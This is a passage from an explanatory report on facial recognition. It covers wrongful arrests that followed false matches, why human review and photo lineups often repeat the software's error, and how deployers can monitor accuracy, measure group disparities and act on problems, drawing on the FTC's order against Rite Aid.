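The lists also differ in what they include. The Post counts Jason Vernau, whom Miami police held for three days in 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software correctly identified him, but the bank had sent police the wrong video, which showed him cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque. In Jacksonville, Florida, a sex offender used another man's Facebook photos on a dating app, and the sheriff's office arrested the man in the photos, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. In either case, a reviewer comparing the faces would have correctly confirmed the match. To catch the mistake, she would have had to ask how the photo connected the person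 to the crime.

Seven of the eight people on the Post's list are Black. Higher false match rates for some groups could explain part of this. Mugshot databases could also contribute, because a group with more faces in a database is more likely to have a lookalike in it.

### Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis, Missouri. Months later, with no other leads, detective Matthew Shute used a facial recognition program to search more than 250,000 mugshots for one of the attackers. He searched with a still from a blurry video filmed by a camera on the side of a bus. The man wore a hood, and a surgical mask covered part of his face. The program's manual says it needs high-quality images, but it returned several names, and Shute built a case against one of the people named, Christopher Gatlin.

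City policy called facial recognition results "nonscientific" and told officers not to base any decision on them alone. In August 2021, officers showed six photos to Feldman, who remembered almost nothing about the attack because of the brain injury it caused. Body-camera footage shows him putting Gatlin's photo on the discard pile and pointing to another man. A second detective, Matthew Welle, did not accept that choice and asked Feldman to think about the attacker's complexion and hair, then to picture the two men in a stocking cap. Feldman then picked Gatlin, and Welle told him to sign the photo.

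Police had no other evidence when they filed the complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail according to the Post, or 17 according to the Federation, partly because he had to return after cutting off an ankle monitor while on release.

His public defender, Brooke Lima, uncovered the problems. She challenged the quality of the image, and an officer mentioned the body-camera recording during pretrial testimony. A judge watched it in February 2024 and immediately excluded Feldman's identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. When Lima asked Shute in court whether his steps had been a reliable way to identify a suspect, he said they had not.

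Gatlin has sued the police, and in August 2026 he added Amazon Web Services (AWS) as a defendant, according to ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026). He alleges that Rekognition misidentified him. AWS says its terms prohibit police from using the service in criminal investigations. Amazon announced that ban six months before the attack, so if Rekognition did misidentify Gatlin, the ban did not prevent the search.

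### Robert Dillon

In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. Nine months later, deputies arrested Robert Dillon, who lives 300 miles away and says he had never visited the town. The ACLU's complaint on his behalf describes the investigation in detail, but it contains allegations rather than a court's findings.

An officer viewed the restaurant's video and photographed the screen with his phone. In the photos, the man's face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, apparently used these photos for a face recognition search and emailed the result to the investigator, Scott O'Connell. In his notes, O'Connell described it as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. According to the complaint, Walters did not say how many other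 candidates the search had returned or warn that the photos were poor.

O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon recalls him saying that he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon denied it and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose, but O'Connell never checked the video for one.

Police then showed six photos to the restaurant's manager. She had been busy on the night but remembered the man as a regular customer, and she picked Dillon with complete certainty. Given where Dillon lived, her memory of a regular customer should have counted against the match. A search of licence plate readers had also not found either of his two vehicles in the county around that date. This proves little on its own, because a driver can miss the readers or use another car. But O'Connell did not tell the judge who signed the warrant about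 either point. He also did not request records of the suspect's food order, which was apparently placed through an online account with contact and payment details.

Prosecutors dropped the case more than two months after the arrest, when his lawyer produced evidence that Dillon had been at work that day, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

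This match nominally received human review. Department policy required officers to treat results as leads and to rely on the agency's "own identity determination". O'Connell had compared the mugshot with the video and reached his own conclusion. The policy did not specify what other evidence he needed.

### Why several checks can repeat one error

The warrant application in Dillon's case presented the manager's choice as support for the software's result, but both depended on Dillon looking like the man in the video.

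When the culprit is not in the database, the analyst has to reject every lookalike on the candidate list. Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, reviewed hundreds of candidates in a search for a man who had stolen watches and picked Robert Williams, who was innocent. Detroit police held him for about 30 hours in January 2020. Coulson later testified that the features that convinced her included the growth pattern of his facial hair and the thickness of his lips. Forensic guidance recommends this kind of feature-by-feature comparison, but lookalikes share real features, so a careful reviewer can list many similarities and still choose the wrong person.

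The investigator may then receive only a name and a score. In Kimberlee Williams's case, some police received even less. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a national mailing list, and an unidentified member ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The bank told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had identified her, but it told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives in those two counties could easily have mistaken the first county's investigation for separate evidence against her.

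A witness is usually the last person to check the match. In a photo lineup, police place the suspect's picture among pictures of "fillers", people they know to be innocent. They choose fillers who resemble the suspect so that he doesn't stand out. But if software chose the suspect because he looks like the culprit, he will probably look more like the culprit than any of the fillers. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, told the Post that some witnesses could not possibly tell such a suspect from the real culprit. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said.

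A lineup is weaker evidence when software selected the suspect for resembling the culprit. In an invented example, police hold a separate lineup for each of 100 suspects, 20 of whom are guilty, and witnesses pick 60% of the guilty ones. If police found the suspects another way, such as through a car registration, witnesses pick 10% of the innocent ones, so 12 of the 20 people picked are guilty. If software found them by resemblance, witnesses pick 50% of the innocent ones, so 12 of the 52 people picked are guilty.

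| How police found the suspects | Guilty suspects picked (of 20) | Innocent suspects picked (of 80) | Share of picks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car registration | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Face recognition | 12 | 40 | 23% |

A suspect in either row had a 20% chance of being guilty before the lineup. If a witness picks him, that chance triples in the first row but barely changes in the second, even though the witness may be equally confident in both cases.

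The witness in Robert Williams's case had not seen the thief in person. Police showed the surveillance video to an employee of the store's insurance company, who picked Williams from a set of photos. The employee was making the same comparison as the examiner, using the same poor video. In more than half of the 15 cases the ACLU counted, a witness looking at a set of photos picked the lookalike the software had found.

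Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* suggests ignoring the software's suggestion and asking what independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the crime. In Gatlin's case there was none. Fingerprints, phone location data and work records can provide such evidence, because an innocent lookalike would share them with the culprit only by coincidence. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit no longer lets officers seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup. Indiana has made a similar rule state law.

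### Contrary evidence and ignored policies

In several other cases, police had evidence against the match or could have found it quickly:

| Person arrested | Who seemed to confirm the match | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | A police officer | DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | A witness at a photo lineup | His arms were covered in tattoos, unlike the suspect's |
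| Kimberlee Williams, on Maryland warrants, 2021 | Detectives who compared the photos | Social media posts placed her in Oklahoma |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | A witness at a photo lineup | She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect was not |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | The victim, at a photo lineup | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the victim's description |

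Many police departments tell officers to corroborate a match. The Post found 23 departments with sufficiently detailed records, and 15 of them had arrested people without any independent evidence, usually against their own policies. These arrests show that a written policy is weak evidence of what officers do. They were not necessarily wrongful, because police can skip corroboration and still arrest the right person.

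Even a detailed review procedure can fail, as it did when the New York Police Department arrested Trevis Williams after a false match. The department has a specialist unit that checks image quality, reviews the matches and keeps records, and investigators must treat a possible match only as a lead.

Responsibility is harder to assign when one agency runs the search and another uses the result to seek an arrest. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, received a match from the neighbouring West Fargo force and sought a warrant for Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. She spent six months in jail. In her lawsuit, she says no record or witness connected her to the thefts under investigation, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*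 reports that the city denies breaking the law and says its investigators also used other methods. The city emphasises that other agencies ran the searches, but admits that Fargo police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training.

A November 2026 ruling may make it harder for police to arrest someone without corroborating a facial recognition match. Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective in Florence, Kentucky, who he says arrested him for cheque fraud based only on a match. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank at the time. A federal judge let the case proceed and said the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified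 immunity, which often protects US officials from such lawsuits. The ruling does not settle what the detective did.

### Live face recognition in London

An officer responding to a live alert has much less time to check a match than a detective does. London's Metropolitan Police held ten trials of live face recognition between 2016 and 2019, and two researchers from a University of Essex project joined officers for the last six. The resulting report, Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (2019), examined both the software and the officers' use of it. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019), by the journalist Tony Thompson, reported that only eight of the 42 matches in those six trials were correct, and the force attacked the findings.

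According to Green, officers judged about three times as many matches to be correct as actually were, which would be about two dozen of the 42. If those included all eight correct matches, officers rejected roughly half of the 34 wrong ones and spared those people a stop, but about two-thirds of the matches they accepted were still wrong. Officers also did worse than the untrained volunteers in the 2026 laboratory experiment, though the volunteers had sharper photos and no time limit.

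Fussey and Murray saw a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to approach the people the software flagged. In later work with other colleagues, summarised in Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*, Fussey offered an explanation. An officer who recognises a wanted man starts from her own suspicion, but with live face recognition the suspicion starts with a computer match, and she has to decide whether to dismiss it.

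Suspicion from a false match can persist even when someone offers proof of identity. Metropolitan Police officers stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, after a false match as he returned from a volunteer shift. He showed them several identity documents, which were independent evidence of who he was, but they held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. He later challenged the force's use of facial recognition in court.

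The Metropolitan Police classed 1% of its alerts in January 2026 as false, compared with 81% in the trials the researchers observed. The watchlists and locations differed, so better software may not explain the whole improvement, and the force decides which alerts to class as false. Police in Western Australia reported eight incorrect alerts out of 209 in a 2026 trial, or about 4%. Like the Metropolitan Police, they publish the rate as a share of faces scanned, which was 0.0009%.

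When 99% of alerts are right, an officer who approaches everyone the software flags will rarely have the wrong person. The presumption to intervene then harms fewer people, but the officer also has less reason to believe someone who says the software misidentified them.

### Successful searches and missing totals

Face recognition has also helped police find the right people. The UK Home Office linked live face recognition to 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025, according to Eurasia Review. New York police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years of using it. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, investigators used it alongside phone location data and social media posts, in an inquiry that led to more than 1,200 convictions. Under most police policies, officers should use the technology this way, treating a match as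 a lead and building the case on other evidence.

Arrest totals don't show how many innocent people the searches led police to investigate. The known wrongful arrests can't be used to calculate an error rate either, because the counts of both errors and searches are incomplete. Few US departments keep records of their searches, and most don't have to report them. Defendants can't challenge a search they don't know about, but when the Post investigated, only seven states explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose that they had used face recognition.

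The errors that become public are probably the easiest to disprove. Dillon, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams all lived hundreds of miles from the crimes. Gatlin lived nearby and couldn't prove where he had been, because police first approached him eight months after the attack. Without the body-camera recording, he might well have remained a suspect. An innocent person in his position might also accept a plea deal, which would make the software's match look correct.

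Successful human review is even harder to see. If an analyst correctly rejects every face on a candidate list, police arrest nobody and no court file records her decision. The known cases are therefore all failures. They show that review can fail at every stage, from the trained examiner to the witness, but not whether it fails in one search in 100 or one in 100,000.

Many cases could remain undiscovered even if the error rate is small. If 1% of New York's 2,878 arrests had been of the wrong person, that would be about 29 people, nearly twice the ACLU's national total.

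## Measuring performance after release

A company that has promised monitoring needs better records than most US police departments keep, but it can't tell from records alone which results were wrong. A deployer can spot many changes in performance within days from figures its system already produces. To measure error rates, it needs people whose identities it knows and more comparisons than it might expect.

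### Cameras, lighting and ageing faces

Pictures in everyday use vary more than test photos. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best software for matching mugshots missed about one true match in 500 on mugshots, but about one in 30 when it compared kiosk pictures with visa photos.

Poor image quality affects some groups more than others. NIST's web page *FRTE Demographics* explains that dim light can under-expose dark-skinned faces, while strong light can over-expose fair-skinned ones. A camera that isn't adjusted for height also photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. Each problem makes the software miss more true matches in the affected group, even if the software itself treats all groups alike.

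Current software can recognise faces despite a lot of variation. In the June presentation *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes searching for himself among 12 million other people. The algorithms found his 2004 portrait even when given a profile view taken ten years later. The remaining errors come mainly from very poor pictures, long-term ageing, children's faces and injuries.

Bad pictures can also cause false matches. Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels in size can get a high similarity score with a stranger's, and that false matches and missed matches both become more common as people turn their heads. A deployer's system should reject very small or sharply turned faces before comparing them, and count how many it rejects.

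Stored photos also go out of date. Grother reports that one algorithm, searching a database of 1.6 million people, missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males who had enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. Some other algorithms did much better overall. A gym with adult members can probably keep the same photos for years, but a school should replace them regularly. Replacing a photo automatically after each match is risky, because a single false match would put an impostor's photo on someone else's account.

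### Changes in customers, collections and attacks

The same threshold can produce very different false match rates for different groups of customers. Grother reports that one algorithm, at a fixed threshold, wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 20 to 35 and one in 1,550 pairs of West African men in the same age range. If a bank used this algorithm in Poland and then expanded to Ghana, its false match rate could rise about 15-fold, even with the same software, cameras and threshold.

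The effect is larger when the software searches a collection. Suppose it compares each new face with 1,000 stored faces, all of men from the same region and age group. At the rates above, an Eastern European man would have about a 4% chance of at least one false match, and a West African man about a 48% chance. A deployer would use a stricter threshold for this kind of search, but a gap between the groups would probably remain. Some products search without comparing faces one at a time, and NIST says testers have to measure group differences in those products separately.

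A shop's watchlist tends to grow, and false alerts grow with it, so the shop should record the watchlist's size alongside the number of alerts.

Attackers change their methods when old ones stop working. They can easily find pictures of a victim's face on social media or a company website, then hold one up to the camera or use hacked software to feed it directly into the system. They can also submit a "morph", an image that blends two people's faces, as a passport photo so that both people can use the passport. Grother reports that software that detects morphs in single images can work well on the morphing methods it was trained on, but doesn't generalise to new ones. A good test result at release is therefore weak evidence that a product will withstand later attacks.

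### When the vendor updates its software

A new version of the software can change what a score means. Grother uses two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, to show how far scales can differ. A 2025 program from Paravision scored the pair 0.41, a strong match on its scale, because fewer than one in 2 million pairs of strangers score that high. A 2014 program from NEC scored the pair higher, at 0.56, but this was a failed match because about one in 500 pairs of strangers score that high on its scale.

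Two versions of the same product can differ too, which is one reason AWS recommends retests. In a hypothetical example, a bank's threshold of 0.80 lets through one in 100,000 comparisons between strangers. The vendor then releases a version that gives most pairs slightly higher scores, and the same threshold now lets through one in 10,000. Fewer genuine customers are rejected, so the bank might think the service has improved.

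Newer algorithms are usually more accurate, so refusing updates isn't a good solution. Grother lists using old algorithms as a risk in itself.

The deployer can keep a fixed set of photos of consenting staff and run the same pairs through the service every week. Since the photos never change, a change in the scores means the software or its settings have changed. A hundred pairs are enough to detect an unannounced change. Choosing a new threshold takes a much larger set. If a new version of the software can't use the old templates, the deployer also needs the original photos, or it has to photograph everyone again.

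### Finding out which results were wrong

To learn which results were wrong, the deployer has to look outside the system, and every source misses some errors or exaggerates others.

Complaints are easy to collect, but they reveal only the errors that people report. Impostors whom the bank wrongly accepts won't report the mistake, and many customers it wrongly refuses may not either. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 customers in each of two groups, and 30 complain in one group but only 10 in the other. Judging by complaints, the first group would seem to have three times as many errors, when the difference might only be that the complaint form isn't available in the second group's language.

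Later document checks are more reliable. When a refused customer proves her identity at a branch, the bank learns that the refusal was wrong. But it doesn't learn about customers who gave up, and people without a passport or time to go there are more likely to give up. Evidence that the bank accepted an impostor often comes from a fraud investigation months later. The number of known false matches from March may therefore keep rising until autumn, so March will tend to look worse than August if the bank compares them in September. It should instead compare the frauds it discovered within a fixed period after each application, such as 90 days.

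Staff can pose as test subjects, as the recruits did in the National Physical Laboratory's street test. Each employee tries to open her own account and then her colleagues' accounts, so the deployer knows the right answer every time. Twenty employees produce 380 impostor attempts, enough to expose a badly wrong setting but not to measure a rate of one in 100,000. Employees also know how to use the system, and few are under 18 or over 65. A deployer with many customers in those age groups needs to recruit outside its own staff.

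Enrolled people provide far more comparisons. A bank with 10,000 customers can compare every stored photo with every other, which gives about 50 million pairs of supposedly different people. At a false match rate of one in a million, it would expect about 50 false matches. If 25 customers had each opened two accounts under different names, the bank would also see 25 apparent false matches that were actually correct. Grother names such label errors, along with twins and siblings, as causes of high scores between supposedly different people. The bank should use documents to investigate high-scoring pairs rather than remove a pair just because the faces look alike.

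Testing the software on random pairs of customers' stored photos also makes it look more accurate than it is in use. Stored photos are usually clearer than live pictures, and two random customers are easier to tell apart than a thief and a victim he chose because they look alike. Comparing each day's live pictures with other customers' stored photos would account for the difference in picture quality, but not for thieves who choose victims they resemble. The bank would also need a legal basis for using its customers' faces this way.

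### Why reviewers are weak judges of rare errors

A deployer might instead ask reviewers to look at a random sample of accepted matches and flag those they think are false. This works badly when false matches are rare. Suppose 1% of accepted matches are false and reviewers perform as they did at the strictest level in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues. They would flag 79% of the false matches but also 33% of the true ones.

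| | False matches | True matches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by reviewers | 79 | 3,267 | 3,346 |

Only 79 of the 3,346 flags, or about 2%, are right. If the deployer counted every flag as an error, it would report an error rate of 33% instead of 1%.

The 33% figure comes from unusually hard pairs, so reviewers would probably flag fewer ordinary matches. If they flagged only 2% of the true matches, 198 flags would be wrong and 29% of all flags would be right.

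If the deployer has tested its reviewers with known pairs, it can correct for their mistakes:

share of matches that are false = (share flagged − share of true matches flagged) ÷ (share of false matches flagged − share of true matches flagged)

In the table, that is (0.3346 − 0.33) ÷ (0.79 − 0.33) = 0.01, the correct answer. But with a sample of only 1,000 matches, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points, so a true rate of 1% could easily come out as zero or 7%. Even with the better reviewers, who flag 2% of true matches, the margin would be about 1.3 points. These margins assume that the deployer knows its reviewers' error rates exactly.

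Checking documents for a random sample of matches is more expensive but doesn't depend on reviewers' ability to compare faces. The deployer can reduce the cost by checking a larger share of the doubtful matches than of the rest. In the earlier example of a bank with 98,040 matches a month, 1,030 scored just above the threshold, and 30 of those were thieves. If the bank checked one in ten of these matches, it would find about three thieves and multiply by ten to estimate the number in that group. It could check one in 200 of the other matches and multiply the result by 200. That part of the estimate would be rough, because the ten thieves with high scores would rarely appear in the sample.

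### Figures to track every day

Some figures don't require the true answer. They can't measure error rates, but they can quickly show that something has changed.

The deployer can track the distribution of scores by counting how many results fall into each range, such as 0.80 to 0.85, and comparing the counts from week to week. If more results fall just above the threshold for a match, the cameras may be dirty or the stored photos may be getting old. A group of almost perfect scores may mean that a thief is submitting the photo from the identity card as his selfie.

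The rejection rate is the share of attempts that the system refuses. It includes both correct and incorrect refusals, so an increase in either can raise it. The next table uses the same bank, which receives 99,000 genuine applications and 1,000 from thieves in a normal month. It assumes that whenever the system refuses a genuine customer, that customer later proves who they are.

| Month | Genuine customers refused | Thieves refused | Total refused | Share who later prove their identity |
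|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 960 | 1,960 | 51% |
| Twice as many thieves apply | 1,000 | 1,920 | 2,920 | 34% |
| A phone update makes selfies darker | 2,000 | 960 | 2,960 | 68% |

The rejection rate rises by about half in both bad months, but for different reasons, which the bank can tell apart from the last column. If it lowered its threshold in response to the second bad month, it would let more thieves through.

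For a watchlist, the equivalent figure is the alert rate, the number of alerts per thousand faces. It can rise because the list has grown, the pictures have got worse or more listed people are visiting. A fall in the override rate, the share of matches that reviewers reject, can mean that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped looking carefully, so it is a reason to repeat the test with known pairs.

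Each figure should be broken down by camera, phone model and software version. Imagine an office with 20 doors, each with 200 entries a day, where the system refuses 1% of entries. If one camera slips out of position and the system starts refusing 5% of entries at that door, total refusals rise from about 40 a day to 48, which could easily be chance. Refusals at that door rise from about two to ten, which would almost never happen by chance.

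### How many comparisons are enough

A system's error rate may be above zero even if monitoring finds no errors. If its true false match rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false matches in *n* independent comparisons is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 100,000 and *n* is 300,000, this chance is about 5%. A deployer that finds no false matches in 300,000 comparisons can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about one in 100,000. Dividing three by the number of comparisons gives approximately the same upper limit.

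Measuring the false match rate takes much more data than putting an upper bound on it. To estimate a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 30% either way, a deployer needs to see around 43 false matches, which takes about 4.3 million comparisons.

False non-matches are more common, so they need smaller samples. The usual formula for 95% confidence is:

attempts needed = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

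Measuring a false non-match rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,500 genuine attempts (3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002²). The deployer needs that many for each group it wants to measure.

| Margin around a 1% rate | Genuine attempts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | about 1,500 |
| 0.2 points | about 9,500 |
| 0.1 points | about 38,000 |

Comparing two groups is even harder, because both estimates are uncertain. With 9,500 attempts in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.28 percentage points, so the deployer couldn't reliably tell a rate of 1.0% from one of 1.2%.

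These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, and they usually aren't. In the office with 4,000 entries a day and 2,000 staff, a group that makes up 5% of the staff would reach 9,500 attempts in about 48 working days. But the attempts would come from only 100 people, about 95 each. If the camera has trouble with one woman's glasses, it will refuse her again and again. Statisticians adjust for this with a correlation, which is zero if one person's attempts have nothing in common and one if they all turn out the same:

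effective sample = attempts ÷ (1 + (attempts per person − 1) × correlation)

If attempts by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, an invented figure, the 9,500 attempts give about as much information as 910 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 0.2 to about 0.6 percentage points. Adding more people would reduce that margin much more than collecting more attempts from the same people.

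Comparisons between strangers have the same weakness. Just 775 people can make about 300,000 pairs, but each person then appears in 774 of them. If the software confuses one person's face with many others, that person can account for most of the false matches. The deployer would need 600,000 people to make 300,000 pairs in which nobody appears twice. A practical compromise is to repeat the calculation many times with random selections of people, not pairs, and report how much the result varies. Any report should state the number of people as well as the number of comparisons.

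### Measuring errors by group

The Federation of American Scientists found that, among the ten best algorithms in NIST's tests, the average false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. It was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

The gap for a particular deployer could be very different. The chief scientist of a leading vendor told the Federation of American Scientists that his company finds a factor of only about 1.5 between racial groups in practice. He has a commercial interest in a low figure, but NIST's results have weaknesses too. Photos with the wrong name attached look like false matches, and they may be more common in some countries than in others. Small groups also give unreliable estimates. I wouldn't rely on either figure for a product already in use, since its customers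 and cameras may differ from those in both sets of data.

The measured false match rate depends heavily on which pairs of people are compared. NIST compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, because the software is most likely to confuse them. If a bank compares all its customers with one another, about half of the pairs will be a man and a woman, and the overall rate will be misleadingly low. In Grother's example, the algorithm's nominal false match rate was one in 33,000, but the rate was higher even for Eastern European men.

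NIST publishes several summaries of the gap, including these two:

- the worst group's false match rate divided by the best group's
- the worst group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For four groups, the geometric mean is the fourth root of the four rates multiplied together.

If four groups have 1, 2, 4 and 8 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, the first measure is 8 and the second is about 2.8. If one more false match happens by chance in the best group, its rate doubles to 2 per 100,000, which lowers the first measure to 4 but the second only to about 2.4. The second is therefore steadier when the best group has very few errors. Neither ratio shows how many people the errors affect, so the deployer should also report the number of errors and attempts in each group.

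### Privacy and what each company can see

A deployer can't compare error rates by group unless it knows which group people belong to, and many bank customers, for example, won't want to tell the bank their race. EU law gives special protection to data on racial origin and to biometric data that identifies people. To monitor for discrimination, a deployer may therefore have to collect data that could be used to discriminate.

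Some demographic information may already be available. An identity card usually shows age and often sex, and the country that issued it is a rough proxy for race. Software could estimate race or skin tone from photos, but lighting changes how dark a person's skin looks, so the poor photos that cause errors would also put people in the wrong groups. The better option is usually a panel of volunteers who agree to give their details and use the system regularly. The deployer can keep those details separate from its customer records and delete them after the test. Volunteers may be more patient and have better phones than other customers, so the deployer should check their results against complaints and rejection rates.

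Deleting data protects people but makes errors harder to investigate. Microsoft says that Face deletes submitted images as soon as it has converted them to templates, and that nobody can reconstruct the original images from the templates. It stores the templates under random identifiers instead of customer names, and keeps data from liveness sessions for no more than 48 hours. If a customer complains a week later, Microsoft has no image to check and can't tell from a template whether the person was who she claimed to be.

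With a service like this, the two companies can measure different things:

| Question | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is a new version on labelled test photos? | Yes | Yes, if it has its own test set |
| Have the scores changed? | Only if it records them | Yes, if it records them |
| Did the door open, or did a reviewer reject the match? | No | Yes |
| Was the result right? | No, unless the deployer reports it | Sometimes, from documents or investigations |
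| Do errors differ between groups of customers? | No | Only if it knows the groups |

A vendor that says it "monitors accuracy" may therefore mean only the kind of monitoring in the first row. A buyer should ask which data the vendor keeps, for how long, and whether it expects customers to report false matches. Microsoft's Standard requires its teams to list their monitoring methods, but a method that relies on customers' reports is of little use if customers don't measure errors.

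Official guidance doesn't yet settle how to divide this work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), an account of NIST's monitoring workshops, mainly concerns generative AI, but the problems it records also apply to face recognition. According to the literature it reviews, vendors and other companies each have only part of the information, and they may not legally be able to share logs that contain personal data without people's consent. The paper doesn't tell deployers how to solve these problems.

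Much of the daily monitoring doesn't need personal data. A count of the scores in each range at each door, with no names, pictures or exact times, is enough to detect a dirty camera or an unannounced update. The deployer should still avoid publishing figures for very small groups, because in an office with two employees over 65, an error rate for that age group could reveal who they are. For disputed matches, the deployer could ask customers for permission to keep their pictures until the deadline for appeals passes. When it asks, it should tell them that refusing would leave them with less evidence if they later appealed.

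## Responding when monitoring finds a problem

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters between 2012 and 2020, according to The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*. Over eight months near the end of that period, its staff logged thousands of false alerts, but the chain kept telling them to act on new ones. The case led to a court order with rules that other deployers can adapt, though they will need to add their own numbers and deadlines.

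### The allegations against Rite Aid

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Rite Aid in December 2023. Its complaint (FTC, 2023) describes a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people whom the chain suspected of theft or other wrongdoing. When the software matched a customer with someone on the list, it sent an alert to employees' phones, usually with both pictures and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

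Staff were supposed to act on a match only if they believed it, so the chain nominally had human review. But according to the complaint, employees followed customers, searched them, and accused them of theft in front of their families. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Another alert matched a Black woman with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair", and they called the police before realising the mistake.

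| Safeguard | What the FTC alleges |
|---|---|
| Testing | Rite Aid asked neither of its two vendors for accuracy results, and did not measure the false alert rate in its pilot |
| Image quality | Many watchlist photos were blurred, badly lit or taken at an angle, against the chain's own rules |
| Training | Staff were due one to two hours, largely on how to use the app, and the chain rarely checked that they had received it |
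| Error tracking | Staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020 |

Rite Aid could have spotted some of these errors without knowing anyone's identity. Employees in the Bronx, New York, added a photo to the watchlist in May 2020, and by July it had set off more than 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of the chain's total. Over 99% of the photo's alerts came from shops in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match". A weekly count of alerts by photo and shop would have exposed the problem.

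No court has tested these allegations. Rite Aid told Supermarket News that it "fundamentally" disagreed with them, and that it had piloted the system in a limited number of shops and ended the pilot before the investigation began. In the settlement, it neither admitted nor denied the claims. The order's "Findings" section covers matters such as the court's jurisdiction, not whether the alerts were false.

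### What the order requires

A judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) in February 2024. It bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or online for five years, and requires the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them. To use face recognition after the ban, or any other biometric surveillance of customers in the meantime, Rite Aid must:

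- test the system before release and at least once a year, in realistic conditions, and measure differences between groups
- record whether each alert was false and what staff did about it
- review the watchlist at least monthly and remove any photo linked to two or more false alerts
- train the system's operators every year, including on automation bias
- post clear notices, and tell people individually when it adds them to a watchlist or takes harmful action because of an alert, unless safety prevents this
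- acknowledge complaints within seven days and answer them within another 30
- stop using the system if it lacks sound scientific evidence of accuracy, or if it has reason to believe that false results could seriously harm people and it cannot promptly remove the risk.

The monthly watchlist review is too slow for the worst faults described in the complaint. One photo set off over 900 alerts in five days. At that rate, a photo added just after one review would cause more than 5,000 alerts before the next. A deployer's software should suspend a photo automatically after its second recorded false alert, though this works only if staff record the outcomes of alerts.

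The settlement included no fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when the FTC sued, and after a second bankruptcy it closed its last 89 shops in October 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). The ban had more than three years left, so the order's monitoring rules never governed face recognition in a Rite Aid shop, and the case provides no evidence of how well they work. The FTC's case page lists the matter as pending and shows no later enforcement.

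### From a limit to a restart

The order's stop rule doesn't set an error rate, so a deployer has to choose its own before release, when it has less to lose by being strict. A usable limit includes a number of errors, a time period, the action to take and the person responsible for taking it. For example, if one shop has more than six false alerts in a week, the regional manager stops staff from approaching anyone there until an investigator reports.

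The alert limit that triggers an investigation has to allow for chance. A shop that averages 20 alerts a week will get six or more in a day, about twice its daily average, roughly 7% of the time. In a chain of 200 such shops, about 14 would reach that number on an average day. Weekly counts are steadier. A single serious incident, such as a search of a child after a false match, should trigger an investigation immediately, whatever the count.

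After that, the deployer and the vendor each have work that the other can't do:

| Step | Deployer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Decides which errors would stop the system, and who stops it | Supplies test results and announces updates in advance |
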